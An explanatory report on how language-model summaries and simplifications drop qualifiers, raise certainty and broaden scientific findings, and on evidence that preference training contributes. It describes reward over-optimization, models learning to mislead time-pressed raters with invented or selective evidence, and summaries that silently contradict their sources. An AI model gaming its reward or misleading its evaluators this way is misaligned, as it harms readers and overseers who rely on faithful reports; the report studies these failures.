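# How making text shorter and easier to read leads AI models to drop or distort information

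## What it means for a rewritten text to be faithful

Language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. People ask them to summarize reports, put medical records into everyday words and explain contracts, and often read only the model's version. That version can be shorter and clearer because it leaves out an exception, a limit or a doubt. Developers train and judge these models largely on whether people like the results. They do this partly through preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, choose over others. Researchers have documented the losses well, but they have less evidence for the natural suspicion that training for helpfulness causes them, so the two claims need separate treatment.

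### Summaries, simplifications and lay explanations

The source text is the text the user gives the model. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines summarization as shortening a document while preserving its information content. Simplification aims to make a text easier to read without changing its meaning, and the result may be as long as the source. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) lists children, non-native speakers and people with aphasia or dyslexia among the readers of simplified text.

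A lay explanation usually adds a definition, or background that a specialist takes for granted. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had models turn menstrual-health records into summaries for patients, and in one version of the experiment they gave the models plain definitions to use. A summary could then explain that heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats, which isn't in any patient's record. In practice, shortening, simplifying and explaining overlap, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a hospital letter briefly wants all three.

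### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

A faithful text adds nothing to its source, alters nothing in it, and drops nothing that would change what the reader concludes or does. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. Maynez and colleagues describe a model's summary of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. The summary placed the election in 2016. That year was correct but appeared nowhere in the article, so the detail was factual without being faithful. The same summary also got Goldsmith's surname and party wrong. If a leaflet misprints a dose, a faithful summary repeats the misprint and so is not factual.

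Maynez and colleagues say the field has no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the source. They accept such additions when they make the summary better, but their own results are a reason for caution, at least for the systems of 2020. Over 90% of the material that summaries brought in from outside the article was wrong. In lay explanations, banning all additions would rule out definitions, which are a large part of their purpose. Ayadi and colleagues draw a workable distinction. A statement about the particular patient needs support in the patient's record, while a general explanation may rely on the supplied definitions.

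A definition of faithfulness that covers only unsupported words misses misleading omissions. For example, a source may fully support the statement "The drug worked" but go on to say "in two patients out of ten". The definition above therefore also covers what the new text drops.

### The kinds of loss

The examples of addition, alteration and omission below are shortened or reworded from Devaraj and colleagues, and the omission example comes from the terms of a licence. The certainty example is from Ayadi and colleagues. The aspirin example is from *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025), which classifies the errors that models make when they simplify scientific sentences.

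| Kind of loss | Source text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | She travelled last week. | She travelled to Alaska last week. |
| Alteration | A shelter has 100 cats and 200 dogs. | A shelter has 200 cats and 200 dogs. |
| Omission | You may add a cover text in the Modified Version. | You may add a cover text. |
| Overgeneralization | Aspirin cut heart attacks in patients over 50 but not in younger people. | It reduces the risk of heart attack. |
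| Doubt turned into certainty | Your cycle may be irregular. | Your cycle is irregular. |

Devaraj and colleagues point out that without the words "in the Modified Version", the sentence in the licence example lets people add passages to the unmodified version too, which the original implicitly forbids. Words that limit a claim in this way, by stating an exception, a condition, a population or a degree of certainty, are called qualifiers.

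The kinds of error can overlap. Vendeville and colleagues list the aspirin sentence as both an overgeneralization and a loss of content. Both labels fit because cutting the age group makes the claim too broad. A claim can also become too broad when a vague term replaces an exact one. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had linguists review GPT-4's simplifications of 104 medical trial abstracts. In one, an improvement in the "endothelial function" of an artery in the arm, meaning how well its lining works, became an improvement in "arm function", which a patient could easily take to mean a stronger arm. About three quarters of the losses the linguists recorded came from vaguer wording like this, and the rest were outright deletions.

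Certainty has to be judged separately from facts because it can change while every fact stays the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. This may well have been true, but the radiologist had not said so. Most of the models in the experiment were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise a sentence's certainty than to lower it. Another model rated the certainty, and its ratings matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical human rater's did. That is a modest standard, because the human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

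### Which omissions matter

Every summary leaves something out, and so do most simplifications, whether a person or a model writes them. Devaraj and colleagues checked sentences from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote at several reading levels. In the simplest versions, 43% of the test sentences had lost the main idea of the sentence they were paired with. This figure probably overstates the loss, since a point cut from one sentence can appear in the next. Still, a test that only counted missing facts would reject competent human editing along with poor machine output.

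Vendeville and colleagues separate the harmless cuts from the harmful ones with sets. Let *S* be the facts in the source text, *G* the facts in the new text, and *I* the facts that are important for the purpose at hand. Then:

- *S* \ *I* \ *G* holds the source facts that the reader does not need and the new text leaves out. They call this "summarization", and it is no error.
- (*S* ∩ *I*) \ *G* holds the source facts that the reader does need and the new text leaves out. They call this "loss of informative content", and it is one.

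The difficulty with this notation lies entirely in specifying *I*. A technical detail may be clutter for someone learning English but essential for someone trying to understand the study. Even people given the same instructions disagree. Trienes and colleagues told their linguists to imagine a patient who might benefit from the trial, and gave each abstract to two of them. The pairs agreed moderately on which sentences of the original had information dropped or distorted, but very little on the exact words.

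One way to judge faithfulness is by what the reader can still work out or do. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) gave people simplified texts with comprehension questions. At least 14% of the questions could not be answered from the texts produced by the best supervised system of the time. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), which studies answers to everyday questions rather than summaries, sorts information by its consequences. Critical information changes the decision or protects the user, while optional information is accurate but safe to drop.

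Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, test whether a summary leads to the same judgment as the full text. They had a model shorten management's discussion of the results in 300 quarterly reports from large American companies to about 4% of its length. Other models then read either the full text or the summary and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish. The summary changed the verdict for 31.5% of the reports. Some of that is noise, because the same models changed their verdict on 7.0% of the reports when they reread the full text.

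The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the context needed to interpret them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the reports and 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back, 37% of the changed verdicts returned to the original, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. So the verdicts depended more on which facts were missing than on how many. However, the readers in this experiment were all models. Human investors may know enough to make up for a missing caveat, or may read less carefully.

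### What a readability score measures

It is much easier to measure whether a text is simple than whether it is faithful. The commonest measure dates from a report for the US Navy, in which Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted several formulas to enlisted personnel. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

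and, as Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, explain, it estimates the US school grade that a reader needs in order to understand the text. Long sentences raise the score, and so do long words. Nothing else enters into it.

A medicine box might carry the instruction "Take one tablet daily, unless you have kidney disease, in which case take half a tablet." This sentence has 16 words and 22 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 22/16 − 15.59, or about 6.9. Here it is beside two easier versions.

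| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily, unless you have kidney disease, in which case take half a tablet. | 16 | 1 | 22 | 6.9 | kept |
| Take one tablet daily. | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.7 | lost |
| Take one tablet daily. If you have kidney disease, take half a tablet. | 13 | 2 | 18 | 3.3 | kept |

Both rewrites lower the original's reading level by about three grades, but one of them would lead a patient with kidney disease to take double the right dose. The readability score can't show which one because, as *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) notes, its calculation doesn't use the source text. "Take two tablets daily" also scores 3.7. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) advises caution with such formulas even as measures of readability.

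The table also shows that readability and faithfulness need not conflict. The version that keeps the exception is the easiest of the three to read by this measure, since the full stop breaks up the long sentence and most words in the second half have one syllable. Cahyono gives a similar example from a real model. A user with a portable generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator out of the rain, and the danger was carbon monoxide. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a note on file that the user preferred short, simple answers. It replied in 23 words and still included the warning to keep the generator away from the house.

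This is possible, but models do not always do it. Across 100 such questions, the same note raised the share of this model's answers that lacked a critical item from 16% to 64%. Across the five models in the experiment, notes about the user made such gaps 14 percentage points more common, but only 3 points more common among answers of equal length, so most of the increase was associated with shorter answers. When Ayadi and colleagues instructed models to preserve the uncertainty in the health records, the models did so more often, but their summaries became harder to read.

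### Why the loss is quiet

If a summary says "Take one tablet daily" but drops an exception, the patient sees a clear instruction that is right for most people and no sign that anything is missing. A reader can look up an invented claim, but *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) observes that an omitted fact leaves no text to verify. A person or program that only checks whether the source supports each statement in the summary will therefore miss the omission. Reading the source would reveal it, but the reader asked for a shorter text to avoid doing that.

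Under the note asking for short, simple answers, Cahyono found that 78% to 96% of the answers with a critical gap, depending on the model, did not indicate that anything was missing. With a different note on file, asking for very short answers without warnings, the generator question got the reply "Under an eave or awning." How much harm such gaps do to people is still unknown. When Cahyono had a model play the user and state a plan after reading the answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23% regardless of the notes. This was apparently because the model filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which someone who doesn't know that generators give off carbon monoxide could not do.

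## OpenAI's 2020 summarizers and what training on human preferences rewards

The people whose choices train a model can miss a dropped exception, just as a patient can, if they judge the summary without checking it against the source. How often they miss one depends on how the model is trained and how carefully they read. OpenAI described both in detail for an early experiment on summaries, and *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) still presents that experiment's stages as the standard method.

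### From Reddit posts to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the posts were about relationships.

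Stiennon and colleagues first trained language models to imitate the posters' own summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize a made-up fact no more than an unusual synonym. That was one reason they wanted a training signal closer to what people care about in a summary, including accuracy.

OpenAI next collected 64,832 comparisons, in which paid labelers saw a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one. Before reading the post, the labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post.

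Stiennon and colleagues then trained a reward model, which takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, preferred summary) − *r*(*x*, rejected summary) )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way. The labeler's reasons appear nowhere in this formula. An invented detail or a missing exception lowers the score only to the extent that labelers noticed such faults and chose against them.

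In the last stage, the summarizer wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the summarizer so that high-scoring summaries became more likely. The full reward was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[ π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*) ]

Here π_start is the probability that the supervised model gives to the summary, π_new is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The main runs used β = 0.05. If training has made a summary 100 times more probable, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the penalty is 0.23. The penalty discourages the model from settling on one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for other summaries.

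### What the labelers preferred

Labelers compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, and labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

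The adjustment was necessary because preference training had made the summaries longer. Labelers in this experiment preferred summaries that fit more information into the 48-token limit, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers rate the summaries from 1 to 7 on separate scales. Coverage measured how much of the post's important information the summary contained, accuracy measured whether the post supported what the summary said, and coherence measured how easy the summary was to read on its own. Any detail absent from the post, however small, limited the accuracy score to 5, and a 7 required that nothing be misleading. Together, accuracy and coverage cover most of what this report means by faithfulness.

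The preference-trained models beat the supervised ones on all three scales and on overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger preference-trained model earned a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the posters' own summaries. In one post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she had no shifts that week. The supervised model wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week, while the preference-trained model got it right.

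This is strong evidence against the view that preference training routinely makes summaries unfaithful. The people who rated accuracy were the same ones who supplied the preferences, or others trained like them, so an error they tended to overlook would be missing from both sets of judgments. But they had the posts in front of them and used a strict scale.

### Too much optimization

A reward model only approximates its labelers' judgment. OpenAI's was good at detecting some factual errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It was worse at identifying good cuts. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about three times in four, while the reward model scored it higher about two times in three. The smaller reward model also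 tended to give higher scores to summaries that ended with "What should I do?", even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

A summarizer optimized strongly enough will exploit such quirks. To see how far this could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an earlier reward model, using drift penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement while the labelers' preference fell, and eventually higher predicted reward went with worse summaries, an effect called over-optimization.

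The most extreme model described a broken refrigerator with the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by complaints and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a roommate, a girlfriend and old scars also mention a failed offer of compromise. Some of those posters may have tried to compromise, but the repetition suggests that the model included the phrase because it scored well.

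No labeler would be fooled by that, and a developer can stop training before it happens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a less visible form, in which too much preference training makes a model verbose, rigid or inclined to flatter even though no measurement shows that it is exploiting the reward. Errors that the labelers themselves reward are a greater worry for faithfulness. A reward model that matched the labelers' judgment more closely would make these errors worse, because it would also copy their mistakes more closely.

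### How a rater can reward the less faithful text

A rater might compare two summaries of a medicine leaflet without opening the leaflet. One says "Take one tablet daily", which is simple and sounds confident. The other includes the exception for kidney disease, so it is longer and takes more thought to read. If nothing shows that the exception matters, the rater may well choose the first, and the reward model then learns to score such summaries higher. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a similar explanation for AI summaries that claim more than the underlying scientific studies found.

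Even a labeler who does check has to weigh one fault against another. OpenAI's instructions listed six qualities of a good summary and told labelers to give more weight to those nearer the top. Capturing the essence of the post came first, clarity second, and accuracy third.

One comparison concerned a post about a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was also having trouble with her bridesmaids. Summary A mentioned both problems but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B was accurate but left out most of the post, mentioning only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the conflict between coverage and accuracy, so it does not show how common that conflict is. A single choice between the two summaries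 gives the reward model no direct sign that the chosen one also has a fault.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how different errors affect people's overall rating of a text. The study used 900 texts, mostly from language models, that summarized news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misrepresenting material in the request, such as the article to be summarized.

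In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in an assertive or cautious tone, and in simple or complex language. Hosking and colleagues checked some of the outputs themselves and caught factual errors and misrepresentations that the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers missed more of these in assertive text. They also rated assertive text higher (a correlation of 0.68), although it is hard to tell whether sounding confident made a text seem good or seeming good made it sound confident.

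If raters behave like this when they supply training data, a summary that turns "may" into "is" has an advantage, because it sounds better and the rater is less likely to notice that it is wrong. Belem and colleagues found that models tend to express more certainty than the original when they paraphrase. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since they did not compare models before and after preference training.

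The experiment gives less support to the idea that raters reward easy reading. Responses in complex language also tended to get higher ratings, and telling a model to write that way raised its ratings slightly. These raters seem to have responded to signs of expertise, which simple language may not provide. People who have asked for a simplified text might judge differently, but Hosking and colleagues did not test that.

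Their evidence that training passes the bias on to models is thin, as they acknowledge. Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, using a different method.

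### Raters who have the source but little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after training. Their tasks were question answering and programming, so the results apply to summaries and simplifications only by analogy. In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read it all carefully.

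Preference training led people to approve the model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was built from human judgments of this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was built from the votes of ordinary chatbot users.

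Before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong in 43% of their judgments, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards they were wrong in 58%, which is worse than guessing.

Wen and colleagues asked the raters what had persuaded them. The trained models had defended wrong answers by inventing evidence, making subtle errors in reasoning about causes, and picking evidence selectively from the passage. Selective evidence is the closest of these to a misleading omission in a summary. However, a summarizer does not usually defend one answer against another, and nobody has shown that it would learn the same tactics.

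### The same model before and after training

Three studies measured faithfulness in summaries at different points in a model's training. Each isolates something slightly different.

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests by imitating good answers. This trains the model to be helpful without using preferences between outputs. They first trained LLaMA-7B to summarize and to answer questions from supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions and conversations. Its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On summaries and full-sentence answers, its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though every prompt told it not to add new information.

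Wu and colleagues considered whether faithfulness fell because the model had begun to write more, which gave it more chances to make errors. Long outputs did lose more faithfulness, but short ones also lost a good deal. It is harder to rule out that the model got worse at working from a source text because they had removed such tasks from the second round of training. If so, any long training without source texts might reduce faithfulness, whether or not it aimed at helpfulness. The faithfulness score also came from an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, so it doesn't directly measure omission.

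Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, come closest to repeating OpenAI's experiment. They compared summaries of Reddit posts before and after training on people's overall preferences, and scored them with AlignScore and FactCC, two programs that estimate how well a source supports a summary. On both, a higher score means better estimated support.

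| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | FactCC before | FactCC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

Five of the six comparisons show a fall. The exception is for GPT-J, which loses 8 points on one measure but gains 3 on the other. These programs often give conflicting results. The GPT-J comparison also uses a preference-trained version made by someone else. LLaMA-3.2 had preference training before its release, so its row shows only the effect of a further round.

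These results seem to contradict the 2020 accuracy ratings. Measurement may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI's labelers could recognize a fair paraphrase that a program scores lower. Training may also contribute, because Ye and colleagues used different models and did not reproduce OpenAI's close supervision of its labelers. Human accuracy ratings of the newer models would help decide between these explanations.

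Ye and colleagues also trained models on preferences derived from automatic factuality scores. Those models scored higher on both programs in the table. But when ChatGPT judged overall quality, it chose their summaries over those of the ordinary preference-trained models only 39% to 43% of the time. The summaries it favored had more detail. The more factual models had learned to avoid errors by leaving out some details, which is an improvement only if the reader doesn't need those details.

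The largest effect appears in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different problem, namely what a model does when a source makes a claim that the model has learned to treat as false or harmful. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair had the same wording and structure, except that one made a claim that models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may add a separate note of disagreement. The difference between a model's rates of faithful summaries for the two kinds of document shows how much its own beliefs interfere.

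Supervised fine-tuning left small gaps. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. After DPO, the gap grew from 6.3 to 26.1 percentage points in Tulu 3 8B, from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tulu 3 70B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B. The errors also became harder to see. On safety-related documents, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

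Zahraei and colleagues then rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a disputed claim was the preferred one, and repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Because they changed the training data, this is better causal evidence than a before-and-after comparison that the choice of preferred summaries affects faithfulness. But DPO is not the only cause, since supervised fine-tuning had already produced some 40 to 45% of the final gap in their own training runs.

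These results don't show that models drop qualifiers to please their readers. The gap was close to zero for political and moral claims, on which the models held no firm belief, and the models were almost always faithful to documents they agreed with. The test also concerns a document's main claim, so it provides little evidence about exceptions omitted from further down. When seven models summarized real social media posts containing health misinformation, they almost never reversed a claim. They usually erred by weakening it, for example by writing "claims" where the source stated something as certain, whereas Hosking and colleagues' raters would have rewarded overconfidence.

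### What careful raters can change

Defenders of preference training can reply that these failures come from the preferences rather than the method, and OpenAI's history supports them. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered poor, because the two groups meant different things by quality. For the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. On a test set, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The summarizers that improved in accuracy were trained on these labelers' choices.

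Later work supports this. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a summarizer of recorded speech that had begun to repeat itself and invent content. Its developers had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of its summaries, trained it on those choices and reported that it invented less. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that such training depends heavily on the quality of the pairs. Faithfulness improved most with good examples of both contradictions and unsupported additions, and worsened when the researchers put far more errors into the data. Even in Zahraei and colleagues' study, one model preferred faithful summaries more strongly after training than before, except on safety-related documents.

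OpenAI could not afford to have its labelers write an equally large set of good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Some of the gain from training on human preferences may therefore come from thousands of hours of careful human work, which might have helped under either method.

The other limit is the length of the source. OpenAI's posts ran to 512 tokens at most, so a labeler could read one in a couple of minutes and know everything a summary should contain. A contract or a patient's file may run to hundreds of pages, and then even a conscientious rater has to rely on spot checks. More time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward came from the judgments of people who had no time limit, but training on it still made wrong answers more convincing to raters in a hurry.

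### The developers' stated rules

Besides training on human preferences, developers influence how a commercial model treats a text by writing down how it should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training but cautions that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

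OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a trade-press account of an earlier update, the Spec forbids a model to steer users through selective emphasis. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models may change a model's communication style, but they may not present the model as neutral while it secretly promotes an agenda.

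A rule against steering plainly covers a model that picks evidence from a passage to defend an answer. It less clearly covers a model that drops the exception for kidney disease when shortening a medicine leaflet, since that model isn't promoting anything and was only asked to be brief.

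## Summaries of scientific studies that claim more than the studies found

The abstract of a medical paper usually names the patients, the dose and the length of the trial. These details limit what a reader can conclude, but a model may drop them to save space. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models broaden findings by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. The sources were 100 abstracts from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles.

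### How a finding becomes broader

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes in the way a summary reports results:

- **A specific claim becomes a generic.** A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no "some", "most" or percentage. "Children like sweets" is a generic, and it could mean some children, most or all of them.
- **The past tense becomes the present.** "The treatment reduced pain" describes the people in one study, while "the treatment reduces pain" seems to cover patients today.
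- **A description becomes a recommendation.** "Patients improved with this therapy" turns into "doctors should offer this therapy".

One of the sources, a report of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease.

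The summary changes "was" to "is" and turns a result about the trial's participants into a generic claim about young people with type 2 diabetes. "Treatment option" also comes close to a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee counted almost the same phrase as a recommendation when DeepSeek used it about a procedure for poor circulation in the leg. The summary omits the dose, the placebo, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the result covers just six months. The trial's conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, also doesn't mention safety.

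Two specialists coded each text as "generalized" if its results included at least one of these broad claims and "restricted" if not. Peters and Chin-Yee also had a third researcher code 100 texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement was high.

The study's main score is the number of summaries with a broad claim minus the number of sources with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim, as did 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of them, for a score of 69. The model broadened a restricted source in 71 cases and narrowed a broad one in 2.

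### Results by model

The table gives this score for the medical abstracts under three prompts. One asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not report a result for that model and prompt.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
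|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored worst, at 69 to 73 with the simple and accuracy prompts. Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude summaries and the abstracts, but this does not rule out a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad claims twice as often as the abstracts did, and its score of 20 was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21.

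Peters and Chin-Yee nevertheless report that ChatGPT-4.5's summaries were significantly broader than the abstracts (p = 0.047) and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were not (p = 0.064), where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. But they had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 to allow for the number of tests they ran, and neither result meets it.

They also conclude that newer models tend to be worse. Scores rose from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, from GPT-4 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, and from each of the three Claude models to the next. But ChatGPT-4.5 scored lower than ChatGPT-4o, and with the simple prompt DeepSeek scored lower than Llama 2.

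Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these rates may not hold today. Grawitch reports in a newsletter essay, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that the three prompts did not reliably produce the broad claims when tried on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Grawitch used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal.

### When "was" becomes "is"

The main score depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also counted each kind of change separately. Under every prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted source equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. For example, both numbers are 41 out of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt. This is largely because a generic claim is, by definition, in the present tense.

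Changing the tense of a finding can be almost harmless. In one abstract, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison with patients who did not have surgery, and presented the claim as the study's conclusion.

Another abstract said that each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This wording presents an association as a cause, and a woman might change her habits because of it. Each of the two summaries counts as one broadened text.

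A summary can also lose details without the score showing it. For example, a summary saying that dulaglutide "improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" would count as restricted under these definitions because it keeps the past tense, even though it omits the dose and the 26 weeks.

Nearly all the broadening by four older models happened in medicine. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already contained a broad claim. Only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals were already broad. With the simple prompt, the same subtraction gives 91 broad summaries of those 100 abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo, 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 for Claude 2 and 83 for Llama 2.

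Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results. The models may partly have been replacing medicine's cautious style with the style of other sciences. This narrows the finding, but it still matters because overly broad claims can harm people most directly in medicine.

### Whether the source deserves to be the standard

Peters and Chin-Yee measured the summaries' faithfulness to their sources, not their factuality. They did not assess whether the sources' claims were justified or whether other trials supported the summaries' broader claims. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims that the text makes.

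Grawitch mainly objects to using abstracts as the standard for judging summaries. Abstracts are short and cautious, while scientists use a paper's discussion section to interpret their results and explain why they matter. Readers expect a summary to include some of this discussion. Grawitch thinks the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but gives no way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

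Abstracts may state a paper's findings less cautiously than its discussion section does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles from eight journals to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and had it rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion got the lowest average rating in six of the eight journals. Ratings differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

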